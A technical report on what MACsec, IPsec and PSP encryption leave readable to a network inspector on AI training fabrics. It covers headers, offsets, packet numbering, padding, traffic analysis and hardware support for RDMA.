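Large AI fabrics route packets by IP address. A switch in such a fabric can't forward a packet whose IP header it can't read, so MACsec has to end at each switch port. Suppose the reference packet travels from server A through a leaf switch, a spine switch and another leaf switch to server B. The following happens:

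1. Server A's network card encrypts the frame with a key it shares with the first leaf switch.
2. The leaf switch decrypts the frame, reads the IP header, chooses the next hop, writes new MAC addresses, and encrypts the frame again with a key it shares with the spine switch.
3. The spine switch and the second leaf switch do the same, each with a new key for the next cable.
4. Server B's card decrypts the frame for the last time.

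The packet is encrypted on the four cables it crosses but unencrypted inside the three switches. MACsec therefore does not interfere with anything the switches do with header fields. They can still hash the five-tuple or the queue pair, add congestion marks and trim packets.

An inspector learns almost nothing from the rewritten MAC addresses, because they already know which two ports the tapped cable connects. Tapping several cables also helps less than it would without encryption, because the same packet has a different key, packet number and ciphertext on each cable, so the inspector can't match two copies by their content. They can still compare frame length and timing, but thousands of frames on a busy training network have the same length.

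An inspector at a mirror port receives the packets after decryption and can read every field, including the memory key and the gradients. Bidgoli and colleagues list mirroring decrypted traffic to an unsecured port as a security concern for operators. With the operator's permission, an inspector can use the same feature to read the headers without handling any keys.

MACsec covers the whole fabric only if every device on the path supports it. If only the long-distance links between buildings use it, a tap inside either building captures unencrypted packets.

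### Host to host across a layer-2 network

Two servers can also use MACsec directly with each other if all the switches between them forward frames by MAC address alone. On Cisco's Catalyst switches, a feature called ClearTag forwards MACsec frames without parsing the security tag. Only the two servers hold the key, so a mirror port on any switch between them shows the same ciphertext as the cable.

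However, the MAC addresses now stay the same from one server to the other, so a tap anywhere on the path shows which two network cards are communicating and how much they send. The inspector can identify the endpoints from the cable, which hop-by-hop MACsec prevents, but can no longer read plaintext at the mirror port.

This arrangement suits a small cluster better than a large one. Switches that forward by MAC address can't use the ordinary ECMP routing of a large fabric, and they have fewer fields for spreading traffic over parallel links. They also can't write congestion marks into the IP header, because it is encrypted. If the operator spreads one server's frames over several paths, the frames may arrive out of order. Cisco's default is to require strict order and reject late frames, which protects against an attacker who records frames and sends them again, so the operator would have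 to permit some reordering.

Bidgoli and colleagues, from Nokia, Broadcom and several telephone companies, propose using MACsec hardware end to end across routed networks. The first router would leave the IP header unencrypted, place the security tag after it, and encrypt only what follows the tag. Routers along the way could then forward the packet without decrypting it. An inspector could read the IP addresses and the traffic class on every cable, but not the UDP ports or the BTH.

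The proposal requires changes to the standard, such as removing the MAC addresses from the ICV calculation so that routers can rewrite them. It also makes the channel identifier mandatory and redefines it to name an individual encrypted flow, so inspectors could read which flow a packet belongs to. Packet numbers are a further difficulty because, if a router spreads one flow over several ports, the encryption engines behind those ports share a key and must never use the same number twice. Bidgoli and colleagues report that most of their changes have been verified on existing networks, but they treat the packet number problem as open.

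### Confidentiality offsets

MACsec's confidentiality offset option lets the sender leave the first 30 or 50 bytes after the security tag unencrypted, though the ICV still covers them. PSP has a similar option, the crypt offset. Juniper's *Configuring Advanced MACsec Features* gives load balancing as the main reason for using a MACsec offset, and Extreme Networks' *Configure the Confidentiality Offset on a Port* gives traffic inspection on devices along the path as another. MACsec's default offset is zero, which hides everything after the tag.

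The two lengths match the headers of ordinary internet packets:

- IPv4: type field 2 + IP header 20 + UDP header 8 = 30 bytes
- IPv6: type field 2 + IP header 40 + UDP header 8 = 50 bytes

With the matching offset, an inspector can read the whole five-tuple. The BTH starts at the next byte, so MACsec hides its queue pair, operation code and sequence number.

If the offset does not match the IP version, the encryption starts at a different place in the packet. Counting through the headers of the reference packet gives these results:

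| | Offset 30 | Offset 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **IPv4** | IP addresses and ports | IP addresses, ports, the entire BTH and the remote memory address |
| **IPv6** | Source address and the first 4 bytes of the destination address | IP addresses and ports |

An operator who sets an offset of 50 on an IPv4 network exposes the queue pair. In the 255 packets without an extended header, the last 8 readable bytes hold gradients instead of the memory address. In a 16-bit format, that is four values per packet. A hidden VLAN tag shifts everything by 4 bytes, so with IPv4 and an offset of 30, the ports would still be readable but the rest of the UDP header would not.

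On a routed fabric, the offset has little technical purpose between switches, since each switch decrypts the packet anyway. It can help a server distribute incoming frames among its processors before decrypting them. The offset mainly affects what a tap can read, so an operator could use it to let inspectors see addresses and ports without showing them any data.

On a layer-2 path, the offset lets switches read the IP header for load balancing, but they can't change it. If a switch wrote a congestion mark or lowered the hop counter, the ICV would no longer match and the receiver would discard the frame.

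### How long a packet number lasts at 400 gigabits per second

AES-GCM requires a new packet number for every frame under the same key. The original MACsec ciphers use a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.29 billion frames before the two ends need a new key.

At 400 gigabits per second, the time this takes depends on the frame size. The protected reference packet has 4,198 bytes, and Ethernet adds 8 bytes before each frame and a gap of at least 12 after it:

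(4,198 + 20) × 8 bits ÷ 400 billion bits per second ≈ 84.4 nanoseconds per frame

2³² × 84.4 nanoseconds ≈ 362 seconds

A link full of gradient traffic would use up the packet numbers in about six minutes. Cisco's switches start changing the key once they have used 75% of them, which would take about four and a half minutes. Seaman calculates that with the smallest possible frames, the numbers last about seven seconds. Cisco's own estimate of a few seconds at 40 gigabits per second looks too low, because Seaman's method gives 72 seconds at that speed even for the smallest frames.

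The usual remedy is extended packet numbering (XPN), which IEEE added to MACsec in 2013. It uses 64-bit numbers but sends only the lower 32 bits in the frame, and both ends keep track of the rest. At 400 gigabits per second, a key would then last for centuries even with the smallest frames. Cisco recommends XPN at 40 gigabits per second and above. Juniper strongly recommends it on 40- and 100-gigabit links and, according to its feature page *MACSec*, requires it on some routers at 40 gigabits and above.

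XPN does not change the size or layout of the security tag, so an inspector can still read the lower 32 bits of the packet number. On a full 400-gigabit link, those bits return to zero every six minutes. In Seaman's example frame, the readable number is about 2.0 billion while the full number is about 161 billion, because the sender has passed through the 32-bit range 37 times. An inspector who counts frames from samples has to sample often enough to notice each return to zero.

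XPN also appears to rule out confidentiality offsets. Cisco's guide states that the XPN ciphers provide no encryption with an offset. A separate note there excludes only the 50-byte offset, but the broader restriction is more explicit. Seaman's proposed new XPN cipher, based on the Ascon algorithm, has no offset either. An operator who follows the vendors' advice on a modern AI fabric therefore can't use an offset to expose addresses and ports.

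An operator who wanted a confidentiality offset at 400 gigabits per second could still choose a cipher suite with 32-bit packet numbers, on equipment that allows it, and change keys every few minutes. In *GCM-AES-XPN Cipher Suites for MACsec*, the 2011 note that proposed XPN, Seaman considered key changes every couple of seconds possible but tight. Seaman also noted that software upgrades can suspend key agreement for about 60 seconds. A key lasts long enough to cover that with 4,200-byte frames, provided the upgrade doesn't begin just before the next key change, but not with very small frames.

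### Hiding frame lengths and addresses

An observer can learn a good deal about encrypted traffic from frame sizes and timing. A draft text from IEEE 802.1, the group that maintains MACsec, warns that they can sometimes reveal even the content. In August 2023 the group published an amendment, MAC Privacy protection, to address this. According to IEEE 802.1's *802.1AEdk* (2023), the sender puts one or more complete frames, together with padding, into a larger frame, which MACsec then encrypts. This hides the original MAC addresses and frame lengths.

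*MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022) outlines the amendment's two ways of sending data. In a privacy frame, the sender wraps a single frame and can pad it to a chosen length. In a privacy channel, the sender transmits fixed-size frames at regular intervals and fills them with whatever data is waiting. It can combine small frames or split large ones to fit, and it uses padding when there is nothing to send. The operator chooses between the two based on the traffic's priority.

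Padding hides the difference between data and acknowledgements, but it adds many bytes if the sender pads each frame separately. A protected RoCEv2 acknowledgement over IPv4 takes 90 bytes, and padding it to the size of a data frame would make it about 47 times as large. Combining many acknowledgements in one frame adds far fewer bytes. IEEE 802.1 (2021) notes that combined frames can have less overhead than ordinary MACsec, since they share one tag and one ICV. However, the sender may have to wait for enough small frames to combine, which can delay training because a step can't continue until its last transfer has finished.

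A privacy channel hides when traffic is sent as well as the length of each frame. Training traffic comes in bursts, and an inspector can use the pauses between them to work out how long each step takes. If the operator runs a channel at a constant 200 gigabits per second on a 400-gigabit link, the inspector sees the same rate during calculation and communication. But traffic above that rate has to wait, unless the operator sends some of it outside the channel. Running the channel close to the full speed of the link would avoid most of that delay. On a private cable, the padding wouldn't displace anyone else's traffic, so the remaining drawbacks would mainly be electricity use and extra processing at both ends.

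Hiding the original MAC addresses matters less on a routed fabric, where they identify only the ends of the cable. The larger frame also has readable addresses, which belong to the two devices that wrap and unwrap the traffic. If those devices are the servers themselves, the inspector still learns which two servers are communicating. Hiding the addresses protects more when one device wraps the traffic of many servers.

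MAC Privacy has the same limit as hop-by-hop MACsec, because a switch that unwraps and decrypts the traffic can copy the original packets to a mirror port. Linux support is at an early stage. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *MAC Privacy Linux* describes a project to add the amendment to the kernel.

### Pause frames

In priority flow control, which many RoCEv2 networks use, a switch pauses traffic from its neighbour by sending a small Ethernet frame over the cable between them. In the standard arrangement, the part of the port that creates these pause frames sits below MACsec, so MACsec doesn't encrypt them. *Incorporating MACSec into PFC Headroom Calculation* (Congdon, Lv and colleagues, 2021) points this out but also reports inconsistent wording in the standard for Ethernet switches.

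Some early products, which Congdon and colleagues consider non-compliant, encrypted pause frames along with everything else. They performed MACsec in the chip that drives the cable, after the rest of the port had finished with the frame. An inspector who sees no pause frames on a MACsec link therefore can't be sure that the network doesn't use them.

Where pause frames are readable, they show which traffic classes the sender must stop transmitting and for how long. An inspector can use them to locate congestion even though MACsec hides the congestion marks in the IP header. The frames are also unauthenticated, so an attacker on the cable could insert false ones and delay a training job. Congdon and colleagues were mainly concerned about links that cross public land between data centres.

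Encrypting pause frames delays them. The neighbour keeps sending until it receives the pause frame, and the switch needs free buffer space for everything that arrives in the meantime. The IEEE 802.1 project *P802.1Qdt* would standardise both the protection of pause frames and the calculation of this buffer space. It was due to finish in November 2025, but IEEE 802.1 prepared a request for an extension in March 2026.

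### MACsec for RDMA in practice

MACsec works below the RDMA transport, so it can protect RDMA without changes to the applications. NVIDIA's network cards have supported it in hardware since the ConnectX-7. According to NVIDIA's *MACsec Full Offload*, the card encrypts and decrypts frames, adds and removes the security tag, and checks for replayed frames. It supports ciphers with 32-bit packet numbers and with extended packet numbers (XPN).

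NVIDIA's documentation from September 2025 describes MACsec full offload as "supported at alpha level only", and driver documentation from the 2024 long-term release has the same note. An operator could instead limit MACsec to the links between switches, but the cables from the servers to the first switches would then carry unencrypted packets, and someone tapping them could read everything.

Inavolu and Hasan demonstrated a different design at the Netdev conference in July 2026. It uses OCTEON data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. The application on the server posts ordinary RDMA operations. A driver passes them to the DPU and copies the data into the DPU's memory, where the Linux kernel's software version of RoCE builds the packets. A hardware engine on the DPU then applies MACsec just before the packets leave the port.

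In shared clusters, only some servers may have RDMA with working MACsec. In this design, software on each server reports whether its network devices have both, and the cluster manager, Kubernetes, places jobs that request encrypted RDMA only on servers with both.

Inavolu and Hasan describe the encryption as running at line rate, but their slides give no measured throughput or latency. The encryption engine may well keep up with the port. The software that builds the packets and the extra copy into the DPU's memory are more likely to limit speed, and a conventional RDMA card avoids both. The demonstration therefore shows that RoCEv2 works under hardware MACsec, but not how much MACsec would slow a large training run.

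Their talk lists passive taps and rogue switches among the threats to unencrypted RDMA. MACsec protects against a tap on any cable whose traffic it encrypts. It protects against a rogue switch only if the two servers encrypt directly to each other across a layer-2 network, because in a routed fabric the switch holds the keys.

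## What do IPsec transport and tunnel modes leave readable?

IPsec encrypts a packet at the sending server, or at a gateway near it, and the packet stays encrypted until it reaches the other end. The switches along the way don't have the key, so a mirror port shows the same ciphertext as the cable. The switches still have to route the packet, so IPsec leaves a complete IP header in front of the encrypted part. An inspector on any cable can read that header, the packet's length and three numbers that IPsec adds.

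In transport mode, the packet's original header stays readable, including the addresses of the two servers. In tunnel mode, IPsec encrypts that header too and puts a new, readable one in front, with the addresses of the two ends of the tunnel.

### The ESP packet

IPsec's packet format for encrypted data is ESP, which Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (RFC 4303), defines. Viega and McGrew (2005), in *The Use of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) in IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, specify how to combine it with AES-GCM. In transport mode, the first packet of the reference transfer has this layout:

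| Part | Size (bytes) | Position | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | 0–13 | Yes |
| IPv4 header, with protocol number 50 | 20 | 14–33 | Yes |
| Security parameters index (SPI) | 4 | 34–37 | Yes |
| Sequence number | 4 | 38–41 | Yes |
| Initialization vector (IV) | 8 | 42–49 | Yes |
| Ciphertext: UDP header, BTH, RETH, gradients, invariant CRC | 4,136 | 50–4185 | No |
| Ciphertext: padding, padding length, next header | 4 | 4186–4189 | No |
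| ICV | 16 | 4190–4205 | Yes, but it looks random |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | 4206–4209 | Yes |
| **Total** | **4,210** | | |

AES-GCM authenticates the SPI and the sequence number without encrypting them. ESP neither encrypts nor authenticates the IP header, so switches can lower the hop counter and add congestion marks without making the ICV check fail.

**Protocol number.** The IP header of an unencrypted RoCEv2 packet has protocol number 17, for UDP. ESP replaces it with 50 and moves the original number to the "next header" field at the end of the ciphertext. An inspector can see that the packet uses IPsec but can't read the original protocol number or the UDP port, 4791, that identifies RoCEv2. Frame lengths may still suggest RDMA, because a bulk write produces a long run of 4,194-byte frames in one direction and 102-byte acknowledgements in the other.

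The **SPI** is an arbitrary number that the receiver chooses to identify a security association, which is an agreement on keys and algorithms for traffic in one direction. Two servers that exchange data therefore need two associations, and their SPIs can be unrelated.

The **sequence number** is 1 in the first packet of an association and increases by one with each packet. As with MACsec's packet number, an inspector can estimate traffic from a sample. The two ends change keys by setting up a new association, so the inspector sees a new SPI and the counter restarts. A 32-bit counter runs out about as quickly as MACsec's. ESP also has a 64-bit counter, but as with XPN, each packet contains only the lower 32 bits.

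**Initialization vector.** In ESP, the sender forms AES-GCM's non-repeating number from a fixed 4-byte value and the 8-byte IV in the packet. Viega and McGrew call a counter the most natural way to produce the IV. If the sender uses one, the inspector can read a 64-bit packet count, even though the sequence number field has only 32 bits. *Implicit Initialization Vector (IV) for Counter-Based Ciphers in Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Migault, Guggemos and Nir) describes a variant that omits the IV and uses the sequence number instead, which saves 8 bytes per packet and hides the longer count.

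The SPI and sequence number stay the same from one cable to the next, so an inspector with several taps can use them to recognise copies of one packet and trace its route. Hop-by-hop MACsec prevents this. An inspector who knows the hop counter's starting value can also tell how many routers the packet has passed.

### Transport mode and tunnel mode

Transport mode is typically for two hosts that encrypt directly to each other. Kent and Seo (2005), in *Security Architecture for IP*, require tunnel mode, with a few exceptions, whenever one end is a security gateway, a device that encrypts on behalf of the machines behind it. Two hosts can also set up a tunnel between themselves. The three arrangements compare as follows:

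| | Transport mode between two network cards | Tunnel between two sites | Tunnel between two network cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable IP addresses | The two cards | The two gateways | The two cards |
| Hidden IP addresses | None | The servers at both sites | The inner addresses, if they are different |
| Readable traffic class | The original | A copy or a fixed value | A copy or a fixed value |
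| Ports, BTH, RETH and data | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| First reference packet (bytes) | 4,210 | 4,230 | 4,230 |

Suppose each of two sites has 1,000 servers behind one gateway. Without encryption, an inspector on the line between the sites could see up to a million pairs of server addresses. With a tunnel, every packet has the same pair of gateway addresses. The inspector can measure the total traffic in each direction but can't tell which servers sent it or how many were involved. But a tap inside either site captures the packets before the gateway encrypts them.

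As Kent points out, merging traffic this way hides a single flow only if there is enough other traffic. If one training job produces nearly all the traffic between the sites, the total will rise and fall with that job's steps, so an inspector can time the steps from it.

A tunnel that ends on each network card hides much less. Its outer addresses identify the same two cards as in transport mode, so it adds 20 bytes to every packet and may hide nothing more. It does hide the inner addresses if they differ from the outer ones, as in a cloud where each tenant has its own virtual addresses. But transport mode can hide those too if the card has already wrapped the tenant's packets in another format. NVIDIA's *IPsec Packet Offload* gives an example that uses VXLAN, which puts a whole Ethernet frame inside a UDP packet. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v1.5.2 (2022 LTS U2)* describes a similar design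 in which the card does all the encryption and the server's own software need not be involved. In both designs, an inspector can read the addresses of the physical machines but not those of the tenants.

### Copying the traffic class

In transport mode, the original traffic class stays readable. In tunnel mode, the sender has to choose values for the new header.

Kent and Seo give two options for the outer header's DSCP, the field that sets a packet's priority. The sender can copy it from the inner header, so that switches give the encrypted packet the same priority as the original, but the inspector can then read it too. Or the operator can set a fixed value for each association, which hides the original priority from both the inspector and the switches. The receiver normally ignores the outer DSCP and keeps the inner one.

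*Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* (Briscoe, 2010) sets the current rules for ECN, the two bits that switches use to mark congestion. In normal mode, the tunnel's sender copies the bits to the outer header. In compatibility mode, for receivers that don't understand ECN, it sets the outer bits to "not capable", and congested switches drop packets instead of marking them. At the end of the tunnel, the receiver transfers any congestion mark from the outer header to the inner one, so the mark still reaches the server. If the inner header shows that the original sender doesn't support ECN, the receiver drops the marked packet instead.

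Copying these bits could let malicious software inside the protected network leak data by varying them, and someone outside could read the message without a key. Briscoe reports that the IPsec architecture treats two bits per packet as a manageable risk. But on a full 400-gigabit link with 4,230-byte frames, two bits per packet is about 24 megabits per second, or 250 gigabytes a day. Copying DSCP as well would quadruple that. The attacker would need to control the bits in every packet and have a tap outside, but an operator worried about the theft of model weights may prefer fixed values to copied ones.

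### How associations divide the traffic

The operator decides how much traffic each association covers. IPsec policies can select packets by address, protocol and port, so one association can cover all traffic between two hosts or only the traffic of one port. Policies cannot select by queue pair. The closest substitute is RoCEv2's source port, which usually differs between queue pairs.

NVIDIA's examples use one association in each direction for a pair of hosts. If two network cards have sixteen queue pairs between them, all sixteen share an SPI and a sequence counter in each direction. An inspector can read the total number of packets but not how many belong to each queue pair. If the operator gave each source port its own association, there would be up to 32 SPIs, and the inspector could count the connections and measure each one separately. Kent and Seo note that such fine-grained associations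 are generally more vulnerable to traffic analysis than ones that combine many users' traffic.

An inspector who sees only part of the traffic can still get the total packet count from the sequence numbers. If packet spraying spreads one association over sixteen paths, a tap on one path catches about a sixteenth of the packets, but their sequence numbers increase with every packet sent on any path. The SPI is the same on every path, so the inspector can group the packets by it and doesn't need the ports.

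If urgent packets overtake bulk data in the switches, a receiver that checks for replayed packets may reject the delayed bulk data. Kent and Seo therefore recommend a separate association for each traffic class between the same two hosts. This also lets the inspector tell the classes apart by SPI.

Each association also takes up memory on the network card, which was among Google's reasons for designing PSP instead of using IPsec.

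### UDP encapsulation and load balancing

ESP hides the ports, so an ordinary switch sends all traffic between two network cards along one path. A switch set to hash the queue pair at bytes 47 to 49 would instead read the end of the IV. If the IV is a counter, the switch would spread one connection over many paths.

Hashing the SPI would help if the operator had several associations between the two cards, but Xu, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report in a draft standard, *Encapsulating IPsec ESP in UDP for Load-balancing*, that older switches and routers can't hash it. Cloud customers often set up several parallel tunnels to get more paths. Each tunnel typically needs its own public IP address, so an inspector can tell the tunnels apart by address.

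*UDP Encapsulation of IPsec ESP Packets* (RFC 3948; Huttunen, Swander and colleagues, 2005) puts a UDP header in front of ESP, but this doesn't restore load balancing. It was designed to get ESP through address translators, devices that rewrite IP addresses and ports at the edge of a private network. The header's source and destination ports have to match those of IKE, the protocol that IPsec uses to agree on keys. Inside a cluster with no address translators, both would be 4500. Every packet between two hosts therefore has the same five-tuple, and the switches still choose one path for all of them.

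The extra header adds 8 bytes to the reference packet, bringing it to 4,218, and reveals nothing new about the flows. It does make key exchanges easy to identify, because IKE messages on port 4500 begin with four zero bytes where an ESP packet has its SPI, which is never zero.

Xu and colleagues propose varying the source port instead. The sender would calculate a 14-bit value for each flow and place it in the port range RoCEv2 uses, and a new destination port would mark the packet as ESP. Existing switches could then spread the flows, and an inspector could tell them apart even if they all shared one security association.

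Xu and colleagues also warn that an outer source port calculated from the inner headers could reveal those headers. RoCEv2 in transport mode would be vulnerable because an inspector who assumes the traffic is RoCEv2 already knows everything in the inner five-tuple except the source port. An inspector who also knew the hash function could try all 16,384 usual port numbers and keep the few that produced the observed outer port. Xu and colleagues recommend including random bytes in the calculation, which would prevent this if the bytes stayed secret. That version of their draft was due to expire on 30 August 2026 and did not yet have a destination port number.

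The IPv6 flow label is another option. In tunnel mode, Kent and Seo allow a server to copy the label to the outer header, but they don't allow a gateway to do this because labels from different servers could collide.

Using several paths makes replay protection harder. The receiver keeps a window of recent sequence numbers and discards any packet older than that window. NVIDIA's VXLAN example uses a 64-packet window. On a full 400-gigabit link, 64 frames of 4,210 bytes pass in about 5.4 microseconds, so the receiver could reject a packet that spent much longer than that in a switch's queue. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the window to the network's speed and load, or turning the check off.

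Packet trimming doesn't work with ESP either. Trimming removes the ICV, and without it the receiver can't verify the ciphertext containing the queue pair and sequence number needed to request a retransmission.

### Hiding packet lengths

RoCEv2 packets are always a multiple of 4 bytes long, so with minimal padding ESP adds exactly 36 bytes to each frame in transport mode. An inspector can subtract those 36 bytes to get the original length. The reference transfer appears as one frame of 4,210 bytes followed by 255 frames of 4,194 bytes, so the start of each message is as visible as it is under MACsec.

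ESP's ordinary padding field can hold up to 255 bytes. This would be enough to hide the 16-byte difference between the first packet and the rest, but an acknowledgement would need 4,108 extra bytes to look like a data packet. Kent advises against using this field to hide lengths and instead defines **traffic flow confidentiality (TFC) padding**, which can be much longer. The sender adds TFC padding after the real data, and the receiver uses a length field inside the packet to find where the data ends. The inner IP header always has such a field in tunnel mode, and RoCEv2's UDP header has one in transport mode, so the operator can use TFC padding in either mode if both ends support it.

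Kent also provides for dummy packets, which the sender can transmit when it has no data. They have the value 59 in the next header field, and the receiver silently discards them. Because that field is encrypted, an inspector can't tell a dummy packet from a real one of the same length.

Padding each packet separately is very wasteful when packets are small. In *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (RFC 9347), Hopps calculates that padding a 40-byte packet to fill a 9,000-byte one adds over 220 times its original length. Hopps's alternative works like MACsec's privacy channel. It sends fixed-size packets at a constant rate and normally adds padding only when the sender runs out of data. With 9,000-byte packets, the overhead is 0.65%, whatever the size of the original packets.

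Someone inspecting such a tunnel can read the addresses of its two ends, the SPI and a sequence number that rises at a constant rate. By default, the sender doesn't copy DSCP from the inner packets to the outer header and sets the outer ECN bits to "not capable", since one outer packet may contain parts of several inner ones.

Hopps permits a strictly constant rate only where the user controls the whole path, as an AI company does within its own fabric. Elsewhere, the sender must slow down when the network is congested. An inspector can see these rate changes, but they don't reveal the hidden traffic unless that traffic causes the congestion. strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program, documents the feature in *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*.

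### The cost of a constant rate

Suppose a training job alternates between one second of calculation and one second of communication, which uses the full speed of a 400-gigabit link. The link is then idle half the time. A constant-rate tunnel has to send padding during the calculation, and if the operator sets its rate below the link's speed, communication also takes longer. Ignoring the small overhead for headers, the costs are:

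| Tunnel rate (gigabits per second) | Communication (seconds) | Whole step (seconds) | Padding per step (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 25 |

At the full rate, half of what the tunnel sends is padding, about 2.2 petabytes a day in each direction. The job hardly slows down. Halving the rate saves some padding but makes each step 50% longer, so the accelerators complete a third fewer steps per day. The lost accelerator time would probably cost far more than the padding. The slowdown is smaller if the job can calculate and communicate at the same time.

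These figures are for a single tunnel that has a whole link to itself. A network card that exchanges data with sixteen others would need sixteen tunnels. At equal constant rates, each tunnel would get at most 25 gigabits per second, even when the other tunnels had nothing to send. Kent made a similar objection in 2005 when discussing dummy packets. Constant-rate tunnels therefore suit a line between two sites better than connections between cards inside a cluster.

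### ESP without encryption

Like MACsec, ESP can authenticate packets without encrypting them. Kent requires every implementation to offer this integrity-only service, and *GMAC in IPsec ESP and AH* (McGrew and Viega, 2006) defines a version that uses the authentication part of AES-GCM. When ESP only authenticates, an inspector can read every field of the reference packet, including the memory key and the gradients.

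The added ESP header and IV move the UDP header from byte 34 to byte 50 and the BTH from byte 42 to byte 58, so the inspector's software has to look for the fields there. Unlike MACsec, ESP has no readable bit that shows whether the sender encrypted the data. An inspector can test for encryption by checking whether bytes 52 and 53 contain the port number 4791 in packet after packet. The IP header still has protocol number 50, so a switch that doesn't look past the ESP header can't use the ports for load balancing.

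### RoCE under IPsec in practice

Because RoCE traffic bypasses the operating system, the network card has to do all the IPsec processing. According to NVIDIA, the BlueField-2, ConnectX-6 Dx, ConnectX-6 Lx and ConnectX-7 support this offload, and newer cards with encryption hardware should too. The plain ConnectX-6 does not. The feature needs Linux 6.6 or later, and tunnel mode is still at alpha level when a virtual machine controls it. The cards support only transport mode and tunnel mode, so a constant-rate tunnel for RoCE would apparently need a separate gateway.

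NVIDIA's example commands use fixed encryption keys, which is convenient for testing. Viega and McGrew require automatic key exchange with AES-GCM, because using the same nonce twice with the same key destroys AES-GCM's protection. A sender with a fixed key could easily repeat a nonce after a restart. In a properly run cluster, an inspector should therefore also see key exchanges between the servers.

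Few measured speeds are available. In laboratory tests, a 100-gigabit BlueField-2 reached nearly 86 gigabits per second with RoCEv2 traffic under IPsec. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reports 58 gigabits per second from a 100-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx port, with either 4 or 32 processors (*CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance*). The user doesn't mention RDMA, so the test may not have used it. NVIDIA warns that bandwidth may be limited on both models at 100 gigabits per second and above. Neither result is a good guide to the speed of a 400-gigabit card.

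Operators also need to check that the card is encrypting RDMA. In *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, another thread on the forum, a user saw ESP packets for ordinary traffic, but RoCEv2 seemed to stay unencrypted. A reply mentions an IPsec offload bug fixed in Linux 6.15 but doesn't establish that it was the cause. NVIDIA recommends checking the card's IPsec counters. A tap gives an independent check. Encrypted packets have protocol number 50, or UDP port 4500 with the extra header, while unencrypted RoCEv2 packets have protocol number 17 and destination port 4791.

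## What does PSP leave readable, and who decides?

PSP encrypts packets from one server to another, as IPsec can, but carries the result in UDP so that switches can still spread connections over several paths. An inspector can always read the IP header, the outer UDP header and PSP's own header. The sender can also leave up to the first 252 bytes of the original packet readable, and a field in each packet shows how much. In an AI cluster, the operator controls the sending servers and so decides how much of the original packet to leave readable.

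### Why Google built PSP

Google runs many customers' and teams' software on the same machines, so it wanted a separate key for every connection. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) reports that encrypting in software took about 0.7% of Google's processing power. To move encryption to the network cards, Google needed a method that could handle millions of live connections and 100,000 new ones per second.

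IPsec hardware usually keeps the keys and other details of each association in a table on the card. At 256 bytes per direction, 10 million connections would need about 5 GB, far more memory than an affordable card has. That problem is real, but Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh also object that IPsec lacks per-connection keys, which seems too strong, since an IPsec policy can select a single pair of ports. They rejected TLS because it works only with TCP and ties the card too closely to the operating system's connection state.

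With PSP, the receiving card calculates each key when it needs it instead of storing it:

1. The receiving card generates a secret device key, which the server's own software can't read.
2. When a connection starts, the receiving server asks its card for a key. The card picks a security parameters index (SPI) and calculates the connection's key from the device key and the SPI.
3. The receiving server passes the SPI and the key to the sender over a protected channel, such as a TLS session.
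4. The sender's software hands the key to its own card along with each packet. The card encrypts the packet and writes the SPI in the header.
5. The receiving card reads the SPI, calculates the same key again and decrypts the packet.

The receiving card calculates each key from the SPI, so it needs the same amount of memory for ten connections as for ten million. The SPI has to stay readable because the card can't calculate the key without it.

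The top bit of the SPI shows which of two device keys the card used. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the card usually replaces its device key once a day and keeps the previous one so that existing connections still work. A connection needs a new key before the card replaces its device key a second time. During a training run that lasts for weeks, every connection would go through a series of SPIs, and an inspector could see each change.

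### The PSP packet

In transport mode, the sender keeps the original IP header and inserts a UDP header and a PSP header after it. The first packet of the reference transfer then has this layout:

| Part | Size (bytes) | Position | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | 0–13 | Yes |
| IPv4 header | 20 | 14–33 | Yes |
| Outer UDP header, with destination port 1000 | 8 | 34–41 | Yes |
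| Next header and header length | 2 | 42–43 | Yes |
| Crypt offset | 1 | 44 | Yes |
| Version and flags | 1 | 45 | Yes |
| SPI | 4 | 46–49 | Yes |
| Initialization vector (IV) | 8 | 50–57 | Yes |
| Inner UDP header, BTH, RETH, gradients, invariant CRC | 4,136 | 58–4193 | Only as far as the crypt offset reaches |
| ICV | 16 | 4194–4209 | Yes, but it looks random |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | 4210–4213 | Yes |
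| **Total** | **4,214** | | |

The Linux kernel's header file for PSP defines the port number and the field sizes. Docs.rs' *psp_security 0.3.1*, which documents a Rust implementation, shows the same packet header in a bit-by-bit diagram.

The **next header** byte gives the type of the inner packet: 17 for UDP, 6 for TCP, and, in tunnel mode, 4 for a whole IPv4 packet or 41 for a whole IPv6 packet. ESP encrypts the equivalent field. On a training network, an inspector who sees 17 in long runs of full-size packets can be fairly confident that the traffic is RoCEv2, even if PSP hides port 4791.

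The version number in the PSP header identifies the cipher. Version 0 is AES-GCM with a 128-bit key, and version 1 is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. One flag shows whether the header includes an optional cookie. The Linux header file calls two other flags "sample" and "drop".

An inspector can learn much more from the SPI under PSP than is usually possible under IPsec, because PSP is designed for one key per connection. If an operator gives each queue pair its own PSP key, the inspector can count the connections and measure each one, as with the most fine-grained IPsec associations.

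PSP forms AES-GCM's non-repeating number from the SPI followed by the 8-byte **initialization vector** (IV). Google's slides in netdevconf's *PSP security protocol* (2024) describe the IV as a timestamp from the card's high-precision clock. *Implementation and Performance Evaluation of PSP Protocol* (Li, 2024) describes a clock that counts in picoseconds.

An inspector could use these timestamps to learn when the sending card processed each packet, regardless of how long the packet then waited in a switch. On a full 400-gigabit link, consecutive packets of the reference transfer would have IVs about 84 nanoseconds apart, and pauses between training steps would appear as large jumps in the IVs. If one clock supplies the IVs for all of a card's connections, the inspector could also put packets from different connections in order. According to Google's slides, the operator can use the same timestamps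 to estimate round-trip times.

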